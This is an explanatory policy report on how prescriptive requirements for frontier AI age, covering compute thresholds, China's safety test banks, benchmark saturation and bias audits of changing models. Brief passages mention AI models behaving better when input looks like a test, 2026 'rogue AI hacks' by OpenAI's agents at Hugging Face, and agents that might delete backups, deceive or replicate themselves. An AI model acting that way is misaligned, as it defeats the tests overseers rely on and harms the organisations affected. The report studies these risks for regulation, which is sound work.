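# Which Prescriptive Requirements for Frontier AI Stay Meaningful as the Technology Changes

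## What counts as a prescriptive requirement, and how one goes out of date

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2024, the European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws that cover these companies, largely because legislators fear that a model could contribute to mass deaths or billions of dollars in damage. People drafting such laws have to decide how specific their instructions to developers should be. Specific instructions are easier to enforce, but they are based on the technology as it was understood at the time of drafting, and frontier AI changes a great deal from year to year.

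### Prescriptive and goal-based requirements

A prescriptive requirement sets out what a company must do, so that an inspector can check compliance without judging whether the result is safe. A goal-based requirement states the result and leaves the means to the company. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, a handbook chapter on regulating frontier AI, illustrate the difference with driving. A limit of 70 miles per hour is prescriptive, and a speed camera can enforce it. An order to "drive at a reasonable speed" is goal-based, and somebody has to decide case by case what was reasonable. (The chapter's own terms are "rule-based" and "principle-based".)

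Regulators in older fields use both prescriptive requirements and broad principles. US biosafety guidance lists containment measures for each class of biological agent, including where a laboratory should put its handwashing sinks. British financial regulators expect firms to show that treating customers fairly is central to their business, but let them decide how to do it.

"Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" would be a goal-based requirement. New York's legislature came close to one in June 2025, when it passed a version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have barred the release of models posing certain risks, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it. Applying such a ban requires judging how dangerous a model is. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, but with a memorandum objecting that it imposed broad obligations "without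 adequate specificity". She had already agreed with the legislature on amendments that brought the act closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's client note *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection was to the bill as a whole and did not single out the release ban, but it is the usual objection to goal-based law, that a company cannot tell in advance what will satisfy the regulator.

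Prescriptive requirements for AI divide further into process rules, which govern what people and companies do, and technical specifications, which govern the model itself or how someone measures it. An Illinois process rule, for example, will require a frontier developer to report any "critical safety incident" to a state agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). For a technical specification, Schuett and colleagues give the hypothetical example that "models must be fine-tuned using reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF), a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

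Many people who write about AI law expect process rules to outlast technical specifications. Companies will still have employees, accidents and internal plans however their models work, while a training method can disappear within a few years. But a single requirement often combines the two. A rule on incident reporting sets out a procedure, and its definition of an incident partly describes what AI systems can do.

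### Trigger, duty and check

Each requirement can be split into three parts. The trigger is the condition under which the duty applies, the duty is what the company must then do, and the check is how anyone finds out whether the company did it.

The trigger in the Illinois incident rule has two parts. The company must be a frontier developer, which several state laws define as one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It must also have learned facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident occurred. The duty is to send the report within 72 hours. The check is when the report arrives, which officials could compare with the developer's records of when it learned the facts.

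Each part of a requirement can go out of date while the others stay sound. For example, the trigger can end up covering the wrong models. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026) argues that the legal definition of a frontier model should be revised as the technology changes, because a definition that is too broad burdens relatively benign models. A trigger can also become too narrow. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, a reporting duty may be as useful as ever but not apply to the companies that ought to report.

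The check can also fail on its own. Suppose a law requires developers to test each model for dangerous capabilities before release and prescribes the method. Results depend heavily on elicitation, which means drawing out abilities that a model has but does not show at first, for instance by giving it tools, better prompts or extra training. Schuett and colleagues point out that the best elicitation techniques can differ sharply between models. A developer could follow a method written for last year's models and record a low score for a very capable new model. The duty to test would still make sense, but the regulator would no longer learn much from the result.

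### Four ways a rule can fail

A prescriptive requirement goes out of date most simply when the technique it names falls out of use. Much of the work on getting models to refuse harmful requests relied on RLHF, but in 2024 Schuett and colleagues were already citing research suggesting that interventions on a model's internal representations of harmful behavior might work better. If a legislature had written RLHF into law a year earlier, developers would have had to keep using the older method, or run a token amount of it to satisfy inspectors.

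A rule can also fail because its measure stops tracking the risk. Regulators rarely observe danger directly, so they use a stand-in, such as a test score or the amount of computing used in training. Even if the stand-in is measured accurately, technical progress or deliberate gaming can weaken its connection to danger. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen diesel scandal as a case of gaming, in which cars passed their laboratory emissions tests but polluted far more on the road.

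Definitions have a different weakness because they can miss new kinds of event. The bill text from the Illinois General Assembly defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must be doing one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. Nearly every part of that definition relies on a prediction about how harm will happen. It would exclude damage that built up through thousands of small incidents, as well as a large harm of a type that nobody thought to list. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws from the think tank CSIS, describes EU law as broader, including infrastructure disruption, rights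 violations and environmental harm. A broader definition is less likely to miss a new kind of harm, but it gives companies and regulators more to argue about.

Finally, companies can produce the documents a rule requires without reducing the risk, which scholars of regulation call box-ticking or symbolic compliance. California's frontier law may have this problem, because much of it "codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow", according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. But if some companies only claim to follow the practices, a legal duty could force them to start, and Brookings reads the law as levelling the playing field. US nuclear regulation is a clearer example of failure. Regulators imposed specific requirements meant to keep the risk of a meltdown acceptably low, but these did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, and operators found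 them overly burdensome. From the 1990s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved toward a more goal-based regime.

Unlike the other failures, symbolic compliance does not require a change in technology, because a rule can be pointless on the day it takes effect. The term "technical obsolescence" applies only when a change in technology has made a once-useful rule pointless.

Going out of date is different from being repealed. Legislators can drop a rule that works or leave an obsolete one in force for decades, so whether a requirement remains in law is weak evidence of whether it still does its job. For instance, an early version of the RAISE Act required developers to have third parties evaluate their models. According to CSIS, the requirement met fierce opposition and is absent from the text that Hochul signed. No technical development had made such evaluations useless.

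### How specific a requirement should be

Schuett and colleagues offer a method for deciding how specific to make a requirement. They place each requirement separately on a scale of specificity, because a law may sensibly be exact about one matter and vague about another. They also distinguish three levels for adding detail: legislation, agency regulations, and voluntary standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Standards are normally more specific than regulations, and regulations more specific than legislation.

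Policymakers should ask four questions to set an upper limit on how detailed a rule can be. The first two are how well the risk is understood and whether it is clear what behavior would reduce it. If either is lacking, a specific rule will probably fail to reduce the risk or soon stop working. The third is how important legal certainty is, which as a rule of thumb favors more detail. The fourth is how closely the companies' interests match the purpose of the regulation. If they differ widely, policymakers have a reason to prescribe behavior, or at least to watch closely how companies interpret a general duty.

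Another four questions settle who should write the detail:

- Which body has the expertise and the information?
- How often will the requirement need updating, and how hard is it for each body to update?
- Whose incentives fit the purpose of the regulation?
- Can the higher body oversee the lower one, or take the task back?

How easily a requirement can be updated bears most directly on whether it goes out of date. Legislatures are usually the slowest to amend their texts, so a statute is a poor place for details that are likely to change soon. Voluntary standards don't always solve this problem, because reaching consensus among many parties can also be slow, and the industry may dominate the process.

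The chapter then applies these questions to nine safety practices that the UK government published before its AI Safety Summit in 2023. The practices were voluntary, but the chapter treats them as if they were legal requirements.

| Practice | How specific a requirement should be | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-scaling policies (company plans that tie safeguards to a model's abilities) | Abstract for now | Experts disagree on which safeguards suit which abilities |
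| Model evaluations and red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) | Abstract for now | The science is young and there are no best practices |
| Reporting and information-sharing | Quite specific | The categories of information are fairly clear, and companies have reasons to withhold it |
| Security controls, including protection of model weights | In the middle | Much depends on implementation, but national security experts have relevant knowledge |
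| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for flaws peculiar to AI | Established bug-bounty programs offer a model only for ordinary flaws |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Rather specific | Standards from other fields exist to adapt |
| Research on AI risks | Relatively abstract | Researchers disagree on priorities and methods |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | The best techniques will probably change |
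| Controls and audits of training data | Quite abstract for now | The risks that a dataset can pose are still unclear |

The nine practices sort better by how settled each one is than by whether the rule covers a process or a technical specification. Schuett and colleagues would keep the requirement abstract for a capability-scaling policy, which is a company procedure, but would allow a fairly specific rule for watermarks, which are a technical feature of a model's output. The watermark verdict is open to doubt, because the chapter also reports that watermarks do not consistently survive tampering. An existing standard makes a rule easy to write, but it does not guarantee that the rule will work. Schuett and colleagues call their framework "a rather coarse tool" and say they are substantially uncertain about many of the exact placements, so the table is best read as informed judgment from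 mid-2024.

Their overall advice was to begin with mostly high-level principles, have regulators and outside parties watch closely how developers apply them, and build up the regulators' expertise quickly. They expected the regime to become more rule-based as best practices emerged. The advice rests on seven assumptions, and they accept that a heavier reliance on rules might be preferable if one or more of them does not hold:

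- Nobody understands the risks from frontier AI well, and the risks change fast.
- Many safety practices are still in their infancy.
- Frontier developers are in the best position to invent better ones.
- The developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
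- Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues admit that the assumption about incentives could support either approach, since a company that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle may also game a rule. The assumption about access to information has weakened somewhat since 2024. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation now has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to CSIS. But the Center works by agreement with the companies, and the regulators who must enforce the new state laws do not automatically see what it learns.

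### The four laws and where they stand

American states have since chosen a middle course that relies heavily on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's version, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies get the means to verify the companies' claims. The reasoning is that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave the public exposed. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, October 2026) similarly argues that lawmakers should begin by requiring openness from developers, because AI "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track".

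A duty to publish a document or file a report by a deadline is prescriptive, though Bailey's wording contrasts transparency with prescriptive rules. An official can check compliance with such a duty without deciding whether the model is safe. Bailey's argument is strongest against technical specifications. Whether disclosure duties keep up with the technology any better depends as much on their triggers and definitions as on the duties themselves.

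Two of the four laws already apply. The EU enacted its AI Act in June 2024, and the act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. SB 53 may soon change, because on November 18, 2026, Newsom proposed adding baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight, an emergency shutdown power and a cap on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems building better AI systems (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*).

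The other two laws have been enacted but are not yet in force. Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have power to write detailed rules under it, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers' duties on safety frameworks and audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

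Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. All three states have prepared for one by letting developers meet certain state duties through substantially equivalent federal standards (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026).

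## The training-compute threshold that decides who is covered

Most duties in American frontier AI law apply once a developer uses more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and the total includes every operation the developer's chips perform during training. (Technical papers usually write FLOP, for floating-point operations.) The threshold dates from 2023, and developers have since changed how they train models and how much ability they get from each operation.

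### From Executive Order 14110 to the state laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the compute threshold as a stopgap. The order described the models of concern as performing well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. It told the Commerce Department to turn this description into technical conditions and update them regularly. Until the department did so, companies had to report on any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, calls this numerical definition a placeholder.

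President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 as part of a general break with Biden's AI policy, before technology had overtaken its compute threshold. The first model that the research institute Epoch AI believed to exceed the threshold was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025 (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025).

By then California legislators had already borrowed the number for SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model reasonably expected to match the performance of a 10^26 model from 2024. This clause would have kept the definition useful as training became more efficient. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly replaced the clause with a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million. The Institute for Law & AI's paper explains that the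 Senate's clause could cover capable models trained with little computation, whereas the cost test could only exclude models. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting in part that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might prove as dangerous.

A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold. According to a California Assembly committee analysis from September 2025, legislators excluded models below the threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust a definition by regulation, both to address opponents' concerns. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature conceded that models from smaller companies or "behind the frontier" may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

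| Measure | Training operations | Other conditions | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Over 10^26 | A lower line, 10^23, for mainly biological data | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| SB 1047, Senate version | Over 10^26 | *Or* expected performance equal to a 10^26 model of 2024 | The Assembly rewrote it |
| SB 1047, final version | Over 10^26 | *And* a training cost above $100 million | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
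| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | *Or* a decision by the European Commission | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| SB 53, RAISE Act as signed, SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million to count as a "large" developer | California's applies now, the others from January 2027 |

### Why drafters chose computation

Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they start training it, but can't test the model until it exists, so a compute threshold lets them know early which duties they will face. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* adds that compute is easy to quantify, hard to manipulate, and more closely correlated with performance than model size or dataset size.

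Training compute was a good indicator of a model's capability when EU negotiators drafted the AI Act. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection, then took up 90 to 99 percent of training compute. Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind explained in a joint 2025 essay that more pretraining fairly reliably produced a more capable model.

Even then, compute was a stand-in for capability, which was a stand-in for risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, observes that early AI thresholds mostly relied on training compute alone. It describes any useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured. Most risks also vary continuously, while a threshold divides developers at a single point. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is not noticeably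 safer than one trained with 1.01 × 10^26, but only the second counts as a frontier model.

Compute is also harder to check than its supporters suggest. Regulators in the EU and the US have relied on self-reported figures from companies, and neither has set up independent verification, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that some companies do not track exactly how much compute they use.

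### Estimating a model's training compute

For a language model, a simple formula gives a good approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction. It takes about four more to work out how the parameter should change. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and then only the active ones count.)

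Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training takes 6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^25, operations, which is nine times the EU threshold but just under the American one. Training on two trillion more tokens would put the model over the American threshold.

Outsiders seldom know both inputs. Epoch AI uses them when developers publish them, and otherwise works from the training hardware and the length of the run. If those are also secret, it infers compute from the model's test scores. When its researchers tested this third method on models with known compute, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, the estimate for the model in the example could fall anywhere from about 4 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so a regulator who relied on test scores could not tell whether the law covered it.

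### How compute loses touch with capability

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same level of ability with less computation. If, for illustration, the amount needed fell by two thirds each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 would take less than 4 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the EU threshold. Anthropic gave some direct evidence of this effect on December 4, 2026, when its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, some of them considerably less. These lower-compute models included some that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese news report IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to algorithms and expected it to speed up as AI takes over more of the research.

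Even with the disclosure, Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold, as Vladimir Nesov noted in the LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Nesov guessed that several versions of Opus, the next tier down, are below it. Anthropic has some reason to publicize low figures, because it benefits from a reputation for efficient training. But McCandlish also called for a lower threshold that would cover more Claude models, which makes it unlikely that the company was trying to avoid regulation.

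Reinforcement learning weakens the link in another way. After pretraining, the model attempts problems in areas such as mathematics or coding, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. SB 53 counts this computation but gives each operation the same weight as one in pretraining, even though it can add far more ability. Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which they believed to be the same model with extra training in reasoning and more time to think. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on graduate-level science questions and from 50 to 95 percent on hard mathematics problems. They guessed that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. OpenAI has not published the figures, and some of the gain came from the longer thinking.

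In the worked example, adding another tenth in compute would bring the total to 9.9 × 10^25 operations, still under the American threshold. The model could improve as much as o1 did without changing its legal status. If reinforcement learning comes to make up most of training, it will push more models over the threshold, but legislators didn't have such models in mind when they set it.

A developer can also replace some training with computation at the time of use, known as inference, by having the model reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a ratio of about a hundred to one, so an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in a model that makes repeated attempts or reasons at length. The ratio must vary a great deal between tasks, because repeated attempts help most when it is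 easy to tell which one succeeded. The user has to pay for the extra computation every time, which is poor value for everyday questions but acceptable to someone looking for a serious flaw in a bank's software.

Neither Biden's order nor the EU threshold counts inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* argues for including it in any measure of performance, but a legislator would struggle to do so because users decide later how much to use. Tools can also improve performance without additional training. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a Claude model a much stronger programmer by connecting it to other software.

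Finally, distillation moves most of the computation into a different model. A large "teacher" model produces outputs and a smaller "student" learns to imitate them, but most policies count only the compute used to train the student. In an early demonstration, the student DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers. At that ratio, a teacher trained with 3 × 10^26 operations could produce a student trained with 9 × 10^24, below both the American and European thresholds. DistilBERT was tiny by current standards, and the ratio may not hold for frontier models. But distillation was common by 2025, when Meta used its largest Llama 4 model to train the smaller ones.

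The EU counts the computation used to generate artificial training data, but Biden's order did not. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating such data took about a quarter as much computation as pretraining.

If only pretraining algorithms were improving, legislators could solve the problem by lowering the threshold every year or two. Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers doubt that this will be enough, because nobody yet understands how much each kind of computation contributes to a model's abilities or how the kinds interact. Two models with the same total compute can now differ widely in what they can do.

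### How many models cross each line

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 operations, including GPT-4, at about 2.1 × 10^25, and probably the video generators Sora and Veo 2. It thought another 22 models were below that threshold but could not rule them out. It listed Grok-3 above 10^26, at 4.6 × 10^26, and more speculatively Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26.

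| Epoch AI's May 2025 projection of notable models above 10^26 | Start of 2027 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative scenario | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive scenario | About 80 | 528 |

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many models are above either line in December 2026, because developers usually keep training compute secret from competitors. The median projection of 30 may be too high because it assumed that leading developers would keep increasing the size of their training runs. McCandlish's disclosure shows that at least one of them released several frontier models without passing 10^26.

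The threshold already covers some models it shouldn't and leaves out others that it should cover. Grok-3, released in February 2025, used more than four times the training compute at which the American laws start to apply, while newer Claude models that helped advance the frontier fall below the threshold. As chips become cheaper, many ordinary models will exceed it too. Epoch AI warned that a regulator would have to handle hundreds of models by 2030 or keep raising the threshold. But raising it would exclude more of the efficient models, so no single value can fix both errors.

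### Revenue tests, designation and rules for whole companies

The three state laws use revenue to limit the burden on small companies. A frontier developer counts as "large", and takes on heavier duties such as publishing a safety framework, only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. SB 53's drafters originally set the figure at $100 million. Changes in training methods don't affect the revenue test, but the test applies only to companies that have crossed the compute threshold, so it can't cover a capable model trained with less compute. It also exempts a well-funded laboratory with no products from the heavier duties, however powerful its models are.

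New York's legislature tried to cover distilled models directly. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, and also any model distilled from one of these at a cost of more than $5 million. Governor Hochul and the legislature removed both the cost test and the distillation clause when they brought the act closer to California's law. Without the cost test, the definition became slightly broader, since a model above 10^26 operations would now count even if it cost less than $100 million. But the act no longer covered distilled models below 10^26 operations, even though distillation was becoming more common.

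The EU's definition is more flexible. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold after considering factors such as its size, training data, test results and number of users. The regulator can therefore correct mistakes in both directions, but only if its staff notice the model and can get the information to assess it. California, New York and Illinois gave their regulators no equivalent power over individual models.

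Another proposal is to regulate companies instead of models. Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers suggest it as a way to avoid defining exactly which computation counts. A law might, for example, apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research. It would then cover all of that company's models, including small distilled ones and those used only internally. SB 53 partly takes this approach, because a developer needs only one model above the compute threshold to become a frontier developer. But several duties still apply only to frontier models, so they may not cover the developer's other models. A spending test could miss a small firm that cheaply modifies a powerful model released by someone else.

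California may move in this direction. The recommendations Newsom announced in November call for baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Ziosi and colleagues treat which companies to cover as one of the choices California has to make even in implementing the present law.

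Anthropic's proposal is simpler. When it supported SB 53, it described 10^26 as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, the EU's figure. That would cover more of the models that matter now, and the revenue test would still protect small companies. Further efficiency gains would eventually undermine the new threshold too.

### Compute as a first filter

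Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms but say a threshold only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, not measure danger precisely. Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers note that a developer's compute is roughly known before training and can be audited afterwards and compared between companies. They also expected new capabilities to keep appearing first among the models that use the most compute. Ansari also considers thresholds useful for screening, provided governments add other checks once a model is in use.

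This is a good defence of the EU's approach. It is acceptable for a filter to catch too many models if somebody examines them afterwards and exempts the harmless ones. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because nobody will examine it. A filter should therefore have a low threshold and a second stage. The American state laws have a threshold ten times higher and no second stage, so the 10^26 threshold alone determines whether a model counts as a frontier model. The defence also depends on the most capable models being among those that use the most compute, which Anthropic's disclosure makes less certain than it was in 2025.

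An outdated trigger can keep a sound process rule, such as a reporting deadline, from applying to the right developers. McCandlish says this has already happened, and that the rules did not cover the 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because they relied on the compute threshold alone. The state's explanation is less specific. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that officials said the hack, by OpenAI's agents, did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That could equally mean the compute threshold or the harm an event must cause before the law treats it as a critical safety incident.

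## Fixed tests and scores in China's standard and the proposed perplexity limit

A regulator can also measure models directly by naming a test and the score that a model must reach or stay below. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a rule that developers must evaluate their models "following the protocol set forth in" a particular document. None of the American state laws contains such a rule, but China has had one for generative AI services since 2024. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI companies agree on a limit based partly on a single number, perplexity.

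### China's question banks and pass rates

Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China file their services with the authorities and submit a safety assessment. The assessment method comes from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. A national standard with largely the same numerical requirements, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It appears in English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. The "T" in "GB/T" marks the standard as recommended, not mandatory, but companies have a strong reason to follow it because it supports the filing process.

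Both documents list 31 risks that a service's output should avoid. Eight concern political and social order, from inciting subversion to promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine concern discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial violations, other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. To test for these risks, the provider builds a keyword list and three banks of questions.

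| What the provider builds | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 | 200 for each political or social risk, 100 for each discrimination risk | Weekly |
| Questions testing generated content | 2,000 | 50 for each of those 17 risks, 20 for each of the other 14 | Monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the 17 risks | Monthly |
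| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 20 for each subject, such as Chinese history, gender or health | Monthly |

Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random from the content bank and read the model's answers. At least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. They repeat the test with software judging the answers, and the required pass rate is the same. They also draw 300 questions from each refusal bank. The model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 percent of the others. The second limit stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. People check at least 4,000 items of training data, and 96 percent of those must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and 98 percent of that sample must be clean.

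These numbers are easy to check, but they measure safety only loosely. A service can give 100 risky answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. The pass rate also averages over very different risks. In a bank of 2,000 questions, only 50 have to be about promoting terrorism or extremism, so a model that failed all 50 would lose about 2.5 percentage points. The provider also writes the questions, so it can make them easy.

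Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and other large developers helped draft the 2025 standard. The editors of the English translation, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, think it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release models.

The numbers also differ in how binding they are. In the 2024 document, the pass rates were requirements, while the bank sizes were mostly recommendations that could not affect the overall result. The 2025 standard keeps the 90 percent pass rate in its main text but moves the bank sizes, sampling rules and refusal rates to an appendix "for reference". It also drops at least one number. The 2024 document called for measures such as suspending service to a user who entered illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row or five times in a day, and the 2025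 standard lets the provider choose the count.

### What the standard assumes about a service

The Chinese rules apply to services that generate content for the public, regardless of how much computing power was used to train the model. They therefore cover ordinary chatbots as well as frontier models, and they still apply if training becomes more efficient. But they don't cover a model that a company uses only internally, however capable it is.

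The tests assume that a user enters a request, the service returns some content, and somebody can judge that content on its own. Keyword lists work mainly on text. The refusal tests also assume that each question has a correct response, either answering or declining. The drafters have already adapted the tests to one change in the technology. The 2025 question banks should cover images, audio, video and every language the service supports, which the 2024 document did not spell out.

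The standard is harder to apply to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as running code or operating websites. All 31 risks are problems with content, but an agent could delete a company's backups without writing anything objectionable. The standard does mention services used for automatic control or critical infrastructure, but its requirement for them is goal-based and calls for protections "appropriate to the level of risk and the scenario".

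In 2024, TC260 came closer to the concerns behind frontier AI law. It told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, replicate itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for any of these risks, and the main text of the 2025 standard has no equivalent passage.

The monthly refresh doesn't solve this problem. New questions can keep up with current events, slang and new ways of tricking a chatbot, and they make it harder for a company to train its model on the exact test questions. But they still fit the old categories, and assessors still judge one answer at a time, so a provider could refresh its bank for years without ever testing what its agent does.

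### How quickly models outgrow a test

Recent benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing models, suggest that a test named in law might not stay useful for long. The ARC Prize Foundation released the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. People could solve all of its environments, while frontier models scored under 1 percent, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

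The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Legislation is slow by comparison. The RAISE Act takes effect about a year and a half after New York's legislature first passed it. Suppose that in March 2026 a legislature had set heavier duties for models scoring at least 10 percent on ARC-AGI-3. No model would have qualified that month, and by November the threshold would no longer have separated the strongest models from merely good ones. The law would also have had to specify the test setup, which alone changed the same model's score by 30 points.

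A test is saturated when the leading models all score near the top. Whether this matters depends on what the rule uses the test for. China's 90 percent is a minimum standard, so if every service passed honestly, the rule would have worked. A saturated test is much less useful as a trigger for extra duties on the most capable models, because it can't distinguish them from the others. The scores may still be useful to a regulator, because if every leading model can answer expert questions about growing a dangerous virus, they probably all need safeguards.

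A test can also stop measuring the risk while scores are still low or middling. A company may train on similar questions, or a model may behave better than usual when its input looks like a test. The danger may also shift, as it has from chatbots' answers to agents' actions. The Remote Labor Index is far from saturated, but it measures success at paid work, so even a perfect score would be only indirect evidence about weapons or cyberattacks. A regulator who replaced tests only when they became saturated would miss these failures.

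### When the tested model changes

Even a good test describes a model only as it was on the day of the test. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how soon such evidence goes out of date. Facchini had language models decide whether to invest in a startup, and how much, while changing only the founder's name and university. He ran the audit in September 2025 and again in September and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total.

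The first audit tested four models. A year later, their providers had retired two and withdrawn another from the access route the audit had used. The fourth was still available under the same name but showed a significantly different pattern of bias. It still favored founders from elite universities, but only about four fifths as much as before. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, and in the two cases that Facchini could check, they gave less than they had promised.

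This is a problem for New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of AI hiring tools and lets them rely on the result for up to a year. The law assumes that the audited system will stay much the same during that year, but an employer that buys access to a model has no control over that. The annual audit has this weakness even though it is a process rule, the type that many people expect to last.

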